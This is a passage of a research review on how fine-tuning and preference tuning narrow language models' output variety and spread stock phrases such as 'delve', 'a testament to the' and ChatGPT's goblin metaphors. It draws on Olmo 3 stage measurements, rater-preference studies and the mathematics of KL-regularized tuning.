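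To test whether narrowing helps a model write long outputs, researchers would have to vary difficulty while keeping length the same. They could have a model continue two half-finished stories of 1,000 tokens each, one with two characters and one with twelve. If narrowing helps, the model should choose from fewer next words or use more stock phrases in the twelve-character story, and still keep track of the characters. If narrowing is only a by-product of self-conditioning, the number of characters should make little difference, or the model should choose from more words in the harder story.

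A more direct experiment would widen the choice of words late in an output by briefly raising the temperature until the branching factor returned to its earlier level. If the narrowing was keeping the text coherent, the text after that stretch should deteriorate. The control would be a model that has the same branching factor but uses varied wording. If its text is equally coherent, the benefit comes from limited choice rather than from the stock phrases.

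### Stock phrases by length and turn

Few researchers have counted stock phrases by their position in an output. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) examined a machine-written book that contains "despite these challenges" 16 times and "I began to" more than 50 times. These are totals for the whole book, so they don't show whether the phrases became more frequent towards the end.

Some increase in repetition with length is normal. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) notes that the longest repeated sequence in a text gets longer as the text does, and that it grows faster in human language than in a random series of symbols.

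There is more evidence for conversations, where turn number stands in for length. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Verbal Tics in Large Language Models*, reported that the rate of stock phrases rose by about 110% between the first and the twentieth turn, averaged over eight models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. This finding is weak, though it would otherwise be the best evidence of a rise with length. The later version of the paper, which reviews other people's findings, omits the measurements. The tic rate is also the share of responses with at least one tic, so it would rise if the responses merely got longer.

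In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had two copies of the same model debate a controversial topic for 20 turns, and repeated this with several models and 20 topics. They compared whole responses, which started out similar across models and gradually moved apart until each model's last responses formed a separate group. The same happened when the copies had no side to defend, so the debating roles were not responsible. The measure combines content and style, so it can't isolate stock phrases, but it shows that models drift towards their own habits as a conversation goes on.

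The clearest comparison with people comes from *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), which examined the moves made in emotional support replies, such as giving advice or acknowledging a feeling. The models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B) repeated a move in the next turn 50% to 56% of the time, compared with 27% for human supporters. The overlap in two-word sequences between neighbouring turns was 0.09 to 0.12 for the models and 0.02 for people. However, the models and the human supporters were in different conversations, and comparing neighbouring turns doesn't show whether the reuse increases over time.

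Zhan and colleagues then trained two small models with one reward for empathy and another for changing moves from one turn to the next. The larger model repeated its moves 26% less than before. Empathy scores from a judge model rose by an average of 25% across the two models, and the combined reward did better than a reward for empathy alone. At least in these conversations, good replies didn't depend on repeating the same moves.

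## Which training stage reduces variety in Olmo 3

Li and colleagues' results did not show whether SFT or preference tuning made the answers more alike. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured variety after each stage of Olmo 3's training. They compared 13 models of 7 billion parameters each on 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, programming, stories and questions about contested values. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95.

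### Three routes from one base model

The Think route produces a model that reasons at length before answering. SFT trains the model to imitate about 2.3 million worked answers from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO then trains it on about 200,000 pairs of answers, followed by reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

The Instruct route produces a model that answers directly. It starts from the Think model after SFT and adds a second round of SFT on about 2.2 million examples without the reasoning. The examples come from a wider range of sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. DPO and reinforcement learning follow, as in the Think route.

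The RL-Zero route skips SFT and DPO and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. Its six versions differ mainly in what the reward covers, such as mathematics or code.

### Measuring words and meanings

Lexical variety concerns wording. Karouzos and colleagues pool the 16 answers to a prompt and count the distinct sequences of one to five tokens. If the answers contain T sequences of a given length, U of them distinct, and the vocabulary has V tokens, the score is

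U / (V × (1 − ((V − 1) / V)^T))

The denominator is the average number of distinct items in T random draws from the vocabulary. Dividing by it should keep long answers from scoring lower just because they contain more words.

To measure semantic variety, the researchers use an embedding model to turn each answer into a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The score is the average distance between pairs of answers, or 0 if all 16 mean the same. The researchers also convert it into an effective number of different answers, between 1 and 16. By default, their embedding model ignores everything after the first 384 tokens, so the scores for long answers may mostly reflect how they begin. For models that reason first, both measures cover only the final answer.

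### Losses by stage

The table shows how each stage changed semantic variety, in percentage points of the base model's level, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Route | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | no such stage | no such stage | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss of variety on the Think route, and more than half of it on the Instruct route, came before preference tuning. The −38 for Instruct is measured against the base model, but Instruct's own SFT started from a Think model that had already lost 62 points. This second round of SFT raised variety from 38% to 62% of the base level, so SFT has no fixed effect on variety. Karouzos and colleagues credit the recovery to the wider range of sources, although retraining a model that had already lost variety may have contributed. Fine-tuning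 the base model directly on the Instruct examples would separate the two explanations.

DPO removed over a third of the variety that the Instruct model still had, but only about a tenth of what the Think model had. The mathematics of preference tuning suggests why. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the ideal result of raising the reward r while penalising drift from the starting model:

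P_tuned(y | x) ∝ P_start(y | x) × exp(β × r(x, y))

Here y is an answer to the prompt x, and a larger β means a weaker penalty. If two answers start equally likely and their rewards differ by only 0.1, a β of 20 makes the higher-reward answer about seven times as likely. A model that already gives nearly the same answer every time has little probability left to shift. But the two routes also used different preference pairs, so the starting point may not be the whole explanation.

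On the three tasks with the longest answers, Instruct lost 49 to 65 points by the end of SFT and only 2 to 11 more at DPO, a pattern not visible in the averages. These tasks were story writing, requests from real users and questions about contested values, with answers averaging roughly 700 to 870 words. DPO cut variety most on tasks such as news summaries, where it removed 44 and 53 points. Length does not fully explain these differences between tasks, because a code-reasoning task with answers of about 620 words lost 63 points at DPO.

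Rewards could still explain a loss of variety during SFT. Olmo 3 imitates answers from teacher models that were trained with rewards, so it may have copied a narrowing that rewards caused in them. SFT on answers written by people would test this.

Imitation can also narrow a model without any preference data. Dierking and colleagues trained models towards one side of a disagreement over values, such as individualism against collectivism. After SFT alone on one-sided examples, the models soon preferred the trained side on nearly all new questions, and they also showed this preference when they answered in their own words.

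Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, found a similar order of losses in the older OLMo 2 7B. They measured how hard each answer was for a separate base model to predict, given the other answers, and weighted the result by how plausible the answers were. On everyday requests, the score fell from 0.481 to 0.329 after SFT, 0.286 after DPO and 0.281 after reinforcement learning, so SFT accounted for about three quarters of the drop.

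RL-Zero shows that reinforcement learning need not reduce variety much, but it doesn't test preference tuning. Its rewards mostly depend on whether an answer is right or follows instructions, and no human chooses between wordings. It also changed the model less than Think's training did. RL-Zero models answered 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems correctly on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think.

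### Similar meanings in different words

Averaged over the tasks, semantic variety fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in the final Think model and 0.11 in the final Instruct model. The effective number of different answers fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. Lexical variety, however, rose on the open-ended tasks. On stories, it rose from 0.23 to 0.80 in the Think model, while semantic variety dropped from 0.54 to 0.20. Lexical variety fell on some other tasks, including school mathematics, where it went from 0.45 to 0.32.

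If these scores are right, tuned models say much the same thing in varied words. The Olmo 3 result looks more like Lord's themes, in which the content recurs and the wording can change, than like a Homeric formula, which keeps the words for an idea fixed. It would also mean that these answers don't rely on fixed wording to avoid drifting.

The result is hard to reconcile with Llama 2, whose tuned answers shared long passages word for word. The measure may explain part of the difference. If 16 answers of 700 words each contained the same 25-word sentence, the 15 extra copies would make up only about 3% of the pooled text. The lexical score would hardly change, but anyone reading the answers would notice the repetition immediately.

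The lexical score also counts repetition within a single answer. Base models are prone to repeating themselves in loops, especially at low temperatures, and Karouzos and colleagues allowed answers of up to 32,768 tokens. A base model that did this would get a low score even if its 16 answers had nothing in common. The correction for length is also imperfect, because it treats all tokens as equally likely, while real text often reuses words such as "the".

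Khoriaty and colleagues largely controlled for length by cutting all the answers to a prompt to the same length. In these trimmed answers, the same lexical score fell along with semantic variety. This does not refute the Olmo 3 result, because they used an older model, a higher temperature and answers of at most 100 tokens. But it suggests that some of the apparent rise in lexical variety comes from how base models ramble or loop.

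The models and their training data also differ. Llama 2's developers relied heavily on human preference judgements, whereas Olmo 3 learned largely from other assistants' answers. Lining up the Olmo 3 answers as Li and colleagues did would show whether anchor spans appear and, if so, at which stage.

### A stock phrase at each stage

Neither variety score measures how often a particular phrase appears. In *Not X, but When*, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) tracked the Mandarin construction *bushi X, ershi Y* ("not X, but Y") through training. They collected answers to 1,061 prompts from 12 open models in five families. In all five, the construction was more frequent after SFT than in the base model. It became even more frequent after DPO in Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, the two families with a DPO checkpoint.

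The preference data are also consistent with the reward explanation. Preferred answers were 15% more likely than rejected ones to contain the construction in Tülu 3's data, and 26% more likely in OLMo 2's. But Peng and colleagues caution that they only observed the rise and did not retrain a model to establish its cause.

Most of these open models used the construction less than people do, so for them it was not strictly a stock phrase. Ten of the 12 used it fewer than 0.5 times per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.94 in human writing and 2.4 to 8.7 in five commercial models. The commercial models that overuse it have no public checkpoints from each training stage, so the researchers could trace the phrase only in open models, most of which don't overuse it.

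They also checked whether the construction was needed in context. In the commercial models' answers, 53% of 307 uses were correct but unnecessary, often because nobody had suggested the idea that the sentence rejected. The share in human writing was 33%, based on only 33 uses. Much of the models' overuse therefore added nothing to the argument, although nearly half of their uses did contribute to it.

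### Removing wrong answers and narrowing the right ones

Some variety comes only from errors, since a model that gets a sum wrong in eight different ways looks more varied than one that gets it right every time. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured semantic variety on six tasks with checkable answers, once among all the answers and once among only the correct ones. If tuning only removed mistakes, variety among correct answers would stay the same.

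How much of the loss remained among correct answers depended on the task:

- On a test of following precise instructions, 83% remained, so most of the loss was genuine narrowing.
- On mathematics, 57% to 64% remained.
- On HumanEval, a programming test, less than 10% remained.

For MBPP, another programming test, the paper gives 38%, but its own scores imply about 65% for the final Think model, so these shares are rough. The HumanEval figure may also understate the narrowing. The base model solved few of the problems, and the measure covers only problems it solved at least twice. The base model's score comes mostly from easier problems, where correct programs may be similar anyway.

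When a model's correct answers vary less, taking a majority vote over several samples improves its accuracy less. On the school mathematics problems, voting over 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80% and the Think model's by only 0.4 percentage points. Think had little room to improve, so a comparison at equal accuracy is fairer. On algebra problems, the RL-Zero mathematics model and a Think model with its reasoning switched off both scored about 49% before voting. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied, and voting raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for the Think model.

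Switching off the reasoning also tests whether the reasoning format causes the sameness. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that it does not, because variety failed to recover while accuracy fell. Their scores support this on most tasks, but not on summaries of Reddit posts, where variety doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. Those summaries also got worse, winning 13% of comparisons with reference summaries instead of 38%.

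### Better stories with less variety

The trade-off is clearest in stories. A judge model, GPT-4.1 mini, preferred the final Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's in over 97% of comparisons. Both models lost 63% of the base model's variety, and the effective number of different stories among 16 dropped from 6.9 to 2.6. RL-Zero models kept almost all of the variety and won about half of their comparisons.

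This does not show that sameness made the stories better. After SFT, the Instruct model already won 93% of its comparisons with the base model and had lost 49% of the variety. DPO and reinforcement learning reduced variety by another 13 points and raised the win rate by four points. The base model is also a weak baseline because some of its answers may not be stories, and there is no set of correct stories to help separate such failures from useful variety.

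The judge may itself favor formulaic phrasing, which could lead it to reward formulaic stories for their style. Peng and colleagues asked two newer models to compare answers with and without an uncalled-for "not X, but Y". Claude Sonnet 5.5 clearly favored the answers that included it, and GPT-6.1-sol slightly favored them.

Some of the lost variety also seems avoidable. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026) describes a method that switches between a base model and its tuned version from token to token. This method achieved better combinations of quality and variety than changing the sampling settings of a single model. If good writing depended on a model settling into one narrow pattern, letting the base model generate some of the tokens should have reduced quality more.

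### Fine-tuning can leave too much variety

Narrowing is not an automatic result of further training. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compare models with the people or programs that produced their training examples. They use the chance C that two independent answers to the same prompt coincide. For answers with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, this is

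C = p₁² + p₂² + …

Four equally likely answers give C = 0.25. R is the model's C divided by the target's, so R = 2 means the model has half as many effective choices as the target. An R below 1 means the model is too varied.

When a model learns from limited data, random differences between training runs raise the expected value of R, and so does the overall size of the model's average error. R also depends on where that error falls. If the model gives too little probability to the target's most common answers, this can outweigh the other two effects and leave the model too varied. Skobelev and colleagues trained small models on invented languages whose true probabilities they knew, and found errors in both directions.

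They then fine-tuned four small Gemma and Qwen models on human data. On survey questions, three of the four began with a median R between 1.6 and 2.9, and all four came close to 1 with enough examples. On programming problems, where the measure was similarity between programs, the models began between 0.74 and 1.64, and their values rose or fell towards 1. These models had already been instruction-tuned, so the experiment shows that SFT on human answers can restore variety as well as reduce it.

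Karouzos and colleagues, by contrast, measure every loss against the base model, which may write more varied text than people do. The 63% loss on stories shows how much tuning reduced Olmo 3's variety, but judging whether its stories are now too similar would require comparing them with 16 human stories for each prompt.

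## The word "delve" and raters' preference for familiar wording

Comparing a model's training stages can show when a phrase becomes more common, but not what in the training favoured it. Researchers have investigated the cause most thoroughly for "delve", one of several words that spread rapidly through scientific writing after the release of ChatGPT. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) listed the possible causes and tested as many as they could without access to AI companies' training data.

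### Choosing the words

Juzek and Ward worked with abstracts from PubMed, a database of mainly biomedical papers, and built their list in three steps:

1. They compared abstracts from 2020, before chatbots were in general use, with abstracts from 2024. Starting with the words that had grown most, they set aside those with an obvious reason to spread, such as "omicron", and stopped when they had 50 unexplained ones.
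2. They had GPT-3.5 summarise 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and write a new abstract from each summary. They then listed the words that were significantly more common in the new abstracts than in the originals.
3. They kept the words that were on both lists.

This left 21 focal words. "Delves" had risen from 0.21 to 14.38 occurrences per million words, and "underscores" from 4.5 to 45.2. The list counts inflected forms separately, so four of the 21 are forms of "delve". Almost all the words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, so chatbots seem to have accelerated an existing trend.

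### What the first study could test

The possible causes included the text the model first learned from, the example answers used in fine-tuning, the model's architecture and algorithms, the request for scientific prose, and RLHF.

Juzek and Ward checked likely sources of ChatGPT's training text, including scientific preprints, news and Wikipedia, and found the focal words far rarer in all of them than in GPT-3.5's abstracts. This suggests that ChatGPT isn't simply using these words as often as its training text did, although nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly what that text was.

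A popular theory held that the words came from the raters' own English, because companies hire many raters in Africa and "delve" might be more common in Nigerian English. Juzek and Ward found no sign of this in a collection of texts from regional varieties of English. But the collection has only about a million words for most varieties, and "delve" occurred about 0.6 times per million words in the 2020 abstracts. Even if Nigerians used it five times as often, a million-word sample would contain only about three examples, so the theory remains largely untested.

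To check the role of architecture, Juzek and Ward compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2, which have the same architecture. They measured each model's uncertainty per word on the human abstracts and on GPT-3.5's. The base model's uncertainty was about the same on both (1.62 and 1.63), while the chat model's was lower on GPT-3.5's (0.89 against 1.05). Something in the later training had evidently made chatbot prose more predictable than human prose for the chat model. The cause could be SFT or RLHF, and because the measure covers whole abstracts, the focal words may have contributed little to the difference.

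Finally, Juzek and Ward asked 201 people in India to choose between two abstracts of the same paper, one with at least three focal words and one with none. In the 607 usable ratings, people slightly preferred the abstracts without focal words, but the difference was not significant. When "delve" appeared in the first sentence, they significantly preferred the other version, perhaps because they already associated the word with AI. Juzek and Ward also suspected that their method had produced bad writing. Forcing "surpasses" into an abstract makes it worse if the paper doesn't report that one thing outperformed another.

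The study pointed to some part of the later training, but did not show that raters like these words.

### The follow-up with Llama 3.2

In the follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) used a model to choose the words. They gave the first halves of 9,853 PubMed abstracts to the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and had each version write the rest. The table shows how often some words occurred per million words.

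| Word | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 |

A rate of 0.6 corresponds to only one or two occurrences in the base model's output, so the exact ratios mean little. "Radar" is on the list because a few of the abstracts happened to be about radar. The overall pattern is more reliable. The tuned model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model, and 813 of those more often than the human authors.

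For the new preference test, Juzek and Ward had the tuned model write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts. They discarded versions that were too long or too short, or that contained well-known "AI words" such as "delve". They scored each remaining version by adding up how much tuning had increased the frequency of each of its words, then chose 30 pairs of versions with similar lengths and a large difference in score. The model had written both versions in each pair without any instruction about particular words, which avoided the forced wording of the first study.

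Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, 90% of them in Africa, to resemble the workers who rate answers for AI companies. They excluded almost half of the data, mostly because people failed the attention checks. In the remaining 4,039 ratings, people chose the version with more of the words the tuned model overuses 52.4% of the time, a result Juzek and Ward report as highly significant.

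The evidence is weaker than that suggests. The main test treats the ratings as independent, although roughly 200 people gave about 20 each. A regression accounts for repeated ratings by the same person, but its reported p-value tests whether the preference differs from 0%, when chance would be 50%. The regression's figures imply a 95% interval from about 49% to 55%, which includes chance. Preferences also varied with the words. People chose the high-scoring version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% in the other pairs.

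Juzek and Ward attribute the change in vocabulary mainly to preference tuning, because supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is not known to cause overuse. Peng and colleagues have since found that "not X, but Y" in Mandarin became more common during SFT, before any preference tuning, so the comparison of Llama models can't show which stage caused the change. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) says human feedback is probably the decisive source of the English "not X but Y", but acknowledges that this extrapolates from research on single words.

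Juzek and Ward suggest that if raters do prefer such words, haste may be the reason. A rater judging unfamiliar text quickly may take sophisticated vocabulary as a sign of quality, which would fit the reward explanation.

### "A testament to the" in AI Brown

Single words are weak evidence of formulaic phrasing, which involves longer sequences. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *AI Brown and AI Koditex*, provide a comparison for a whole phrase. They gave 13 models from five companies the first 500 words of each text in BE21, a collection of 500 British texts from before the spread of chatbots. The models' continuations form the AI Brown corpus, about 27 million tokens of English.

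| Phrase | Human texts, per million | Models, per million |
|---|---|---|
| testament to | 7 | 222 |
| a testament to the | 0 | 163 |

The models used "testament to" about 30 times as often as people did, and almost three quarters of their uses were part of the same four-word phrase. The human texts total only about a million words, so the four-word phrase could still occur once or twice per million words in human writing generally.

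The phrase was common in tuned models from several companies and rare or absent in base models. The tuned models had instructions to continue each text in its own style, so they used the phrase where the source gave them little reason to. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) found that the base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to the style of the human texts overall.

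Companies collect their own preference data, so a phrase that several companies' models share needs a common explanation. Raters at all of these companies may like it. Milička and colleagues suggest instead that developers train new models on text written by older ones, which passes the phrase along. As with Olmo 3's loss of variety, the phrase could then enter a model during SFT but originate in the reward used to train another model.

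### Raters prefer text that a base model finds likely

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that raters favour typical text of any kind, because people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process. A preference for particular words would instead have to be discovered word by word. The reading experiments on formulas make the general preference plausible, since participants read familiar phrases faster.

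Zhang and colleagues measure how typical an answer is by the probability a base model gives it. They took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rate answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. Both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. Zhang and colleagues then fitted

P(raters find answer A more helpful than B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × (ℓ_A − ℓ_B)))

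where ℓ is the average log probability per token under the base model. If typicality made no difference, α would be zero. It came out at 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. An increase of one standard deviation in the typicality gap raised the odds of being judged more helpful by 42% to 47%. A larger analysis of 28,283 pairs, which adjusted for differences in correctness, gave an α of 0.46 to 0.49.

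In the study's four other preference datasets, the preferred answer was the more probable one in 54% to 62% of pairs, depending on the dataset and base model. This evidence is weaker because the pairs were not matched for correctness, and GPT-4 rather than people judged one of the datasets.

"Bias" may be the wrong word. Two equally correct answers can still differ in clarity and organisation, and a base model gives muddled text a low probability, so raters who chose the clearer answer would also produce a positive α. The result supports a link between typicality and reward, but it doesn't rule out that the more typical answer was better.

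### How a small preference becomes a large one

Preference tuning with a penalty for drift looks for the distribution over answers, π, that maximises

average of R(y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

R(y) is the reward for answer y, and π_ref is the starting model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from it. The weight β is large when the penalty is strict. (In the formula from Dierking and colleagues, β multiplied the reward, so a larger value meant a weaker penalty.)

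Written out as a sum over answers, the objective is

Σ π(y) × [R(y) − β × ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))]

Putting the reward inside the logarithm gives

−β × Σ π(y) × ln( π(y) / (π_ref(y) × exp(R(y)/β)) )

Apart from a constant, this is −β times the divergence between π and a distribution proportional to π_ref × exp(R/β). A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best possible π is

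π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(R(y)/β)

Now suppose that the reward combines the answer's real quality r with a bonus for typicality, so that R = r + α ln π_ref. The bonus contributes a factor of exp(α ln π_ref / β), which is π_ref raised to the power α/β. The result is

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r(y)/β)

When two answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for both and only the power matters. For example, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 6. If the starting model uses two equally good phrasings 60% and 40% of the time, the first rises to about 92%, since 0.6⁶ is about 0.0467 and 0.4⁶ is about 0.0041. It would rise to only 69% with β = 0.5, and to about 99% with β = 0.05.

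The effect accumulates over a long answer. If an answer contains ten independent choices of this kind, the starting model takes the more common option all ten times in about 0.6% of its answers. After tuning with β = 0.1, it does so in about 43%. Many samples would then contain the same phrases in the same order, much like Li and colleagues' anchor spans, even if the model had no plan and the phrases had no benefit.

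The same mechanism would produce thrift, because it leaves one dominant phrase in each slot. But it applies the same exponent to every choice, so it doesn't predict more stock phrases per thousand words in longer or harder pieces. Such a rise in good text would need another explanation.

The size of the effect is much less certain than the worked example suggests. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log probability per token, but the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer. For a 200-token answer, an α of 0.57 on the per-token scale becomes 0.57/200, or about 0.003, on the whole-answer scale. With β = 0.1, the exponent is then about 1.03, and 60% stays at about 60%. With β = 0.001, the exponent is about 3.9, and 60% becomes 83%. Typicality bias may therefore have a strong effect or almost none, depending on how strictly a developer penalises drift.

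### One favourite without biased raters

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, start from the same optimum but without the typicality bonus. They compare two answers:

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = (π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)) × exp((R(y₁) − R(y₂)) / β)

If the starting model gives two answers equal probability and their rewards differ by 0.1, a β of 0.001 makes the higher-scoring answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. GX-Chen and colleagues describe this value of β as common. A reward difference this small could easily be noise in the reward model. The objective can therefore favor a single answer almost exclusively even if raters don't prefer familiar wording, and that answer need not be the most typical one.

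When the rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and the two answers keep their original ratio, whatever the value of β. Two equally rewarded phrasings that start at 60% and 40% would stay there, even with a weaker penalty. If the starting model strongly prefers one of two equally rewarded correct answers, the tuned model will too.

Actual training can narrow the choice further than this. GX-Chen and colleagues asked a small Qwen model to pick 1 or 2 at random and rewarded both equally. Across a range of penalties and random seeds, all but one run settled on a single answer. Most settled on 1, which the starting model preferred, but the ideal solution can't explain a run that settled on 2, so chance events during training must have contributed. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the pressure towards one answer to maximising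 average reward, which the penalty only opposes.

GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy is to adjust the rewards of all answers above a quality threshold so that an ideally trained model would be equally likely to give any of them. Answers that the starting model is less likely to give get a larger bonus. They tested this on open-ended chat requests with a Qwen model of 1.7 billion parameters. The better version of the remedy produced more varied wording than two standard methods, and 4.6 distinct kinds of answer per prompt compared with their 3.9 and 4.0. It also scored higher on a reward model not used in training, so at least on these requests, good answers didn't depend on narrow wording. A separate measure of variety in meaning barely changed.

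### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues propose Verbalized Sampling, a remedy that requires no training. The user prompts the model for several answers with their probabilities, for example five jokes about coffee. They reason that a tuned model gives the most typical response to any prompt, so a request for one joke produces the best-known joke, while a request for a distribution produces a varied set.

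In one of their examples, they asked for a story beginning "Without a goodbye," and three samples from an ordinary prompt all continued "Elara vanished. Her side of the bed was cold". With the new prompt, one story was about an email from an old friend, another about the last star going out, and a third about a DJ who collapses at a dance.

In creative writing, the method made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied in meaning. People also rated how different the two outputs in each pair were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

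| Task | One answer per request | A list of answers | A list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the gain came from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also questions whether the probabilities add much. With GPT-4o and up to 100 answers to simple questions, a plain request for a list covered 92.8% of the possible answers. Adding probabilities to that request lowered coverage to 87.2%, and the original Verbalized Sampling prompt covered 77.6%. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92.4%, 93.8% and 89.3% respectively.

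The basic version of the prompt lowered quality scores somewhat, though less in larger models. Versions that asked the model to reason first or spread the request over several turns improved the larger models' scores. On factual questions with many valid answers, nearly every answer was still correct. Tuned models therefore seem to retain much of the variety that ordinary prompts don't bring out, and they can produce it without writing worse poems or jokes. These texts are short, so they don't test whether familiar phrases help hold a long answer together.

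Zhang and colleagues also tested the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 after each training stage. The base model's variety score on poems was 45.4%. With ordinary prompts, it fell to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO, while Verbalized Sampling kept it at around 30%. About 70% of the loss with ordinary prompts came before Tülu 3 had learned from any preference pairs, so typicality bias in those pairs can explain only the later part. Most of Olmo 3's loss also came before it learned from preference pairs.

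### Phrases that are rare in human writing

Raising probabilities to a power makes common options more common and rare ones rarer. With an exponent of 6, a phrase that the starting model uses 10% of the time, against 90% for a rival phrase, almost disappears. Some habits fade this way. In *The Last Fingerprint* (2026), two versions of Llama 3.1 8B wrote ten essays each. The base version used four em dashes in about 8,200 words, and the tuned version used none in about 9,200.

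Typicality bias thus amplifies what the starting model already favours, but the best-known stock phrases are ones that people and base models seldom use. In *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, Juzek (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini complete 100,000 half-sentences from English news. "Emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's continuations but only 16 of the human ones, and "additionally" appeared in 421 of the model's and none of the human ones. Juzek always took the model's most probable token, which exaggerates the contrast. Even so, "emphasize" is unlikely to have been the journalists' usual choice, since they used it so rarely.

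A phrase can be rare and still be the most common way to express an idea, if there are enough alternatives. Suppose a writer uses one phrase 4% of the time and 48 others 2% of the time each. Raising these probabilities to the power of 6 and rescaling them to sum to 100% increases the first phrase's share to 57%. "A testament to the" could have become common this way if people express the same idea in dozens of other ways. To find out, researchers would have to list the alternatives in a base model and check whether this phrase was already slightly more likely than each of them.

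Otherwise, something has to favour the phrase directly. A reward can do this, as one did for goblins in ChatGPT. Even the slight preference in Juzek and Ward's second experiment might be enough, if it is real. A 52.4% preference corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.1. With β = 0.1, that difference would make the preferred kind of abstract 2.6 times as likely relative to the other, well below the 29-fold rise in "underscore". With β = 0.03, the factor would be about 25. But raters were comparing whole abstracts that differed in many words, so the effect of any one word would be smaller.

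SFT can also introduce formulaic phrases. The penalty usually measures drift from the model after SFT, so a phrase that was rare in the base model may already be common when preference tuning begins. If the example answers came from another chatbot, they could have introduced "a testament to the", and raters who prefer typical text would then have made it even more common.

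## Goblins in ChatGPT and collapse onto a single word

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how ChatGPT came to fill its metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures, and traces much of the habit to a single reward. OpenAI could search its own rewards and training data for the cause, while outsiders can only infer which part of training favoured "delve".

### How OpenAI found the reward

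OpenAI first checked how often ChatGPT used "goblin" and "gremlin" in November 2025, soon after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI was looking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen the two words a few times asked to include them. Since the launch, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's responses had risen by 175% and the use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this alarming at the time, and it gives no absolute rates, so the words may still have been rare.

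GPT-5.4 brought a larger rise and a second investigation. This time OpenAI found that the creatures came mostly from users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Its system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation, described a playful mentor who must "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses and 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Per response, that is about 78 times the rate elsewhere:

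(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

OpenAI argued that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly. A prompt that asks for playfulness could partly explain the uneven spread, but not why the habit grew from one model to the next, so the company looked for a cause in training.

OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers the model had written during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

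Comparing answers to the same task rules out differences in subject matter. However, an answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too, and a reward for playfulness would favour it for those other features. The 76.2% is also a share of datasets, so it doesn't show how large the advantage was. A stricter check would replace "goblin" with a plain word, leave the rest of the answer unchanged, and score it again.

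A modest reward advantage could have been enough to produce the 175% rise that OpenAI first measured, which is a factor of 2.75. In the formula for ideal tuning with a drift penalty, a reward advantage equal to the penalty's weight β multiplies the odds of an answer by e, or about 2.72. OpenAI publishes neither the weight nor the size of the advantage, so this calculation can't confirm that the advantage was modest.

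### Goblins without the Nerdy prompt

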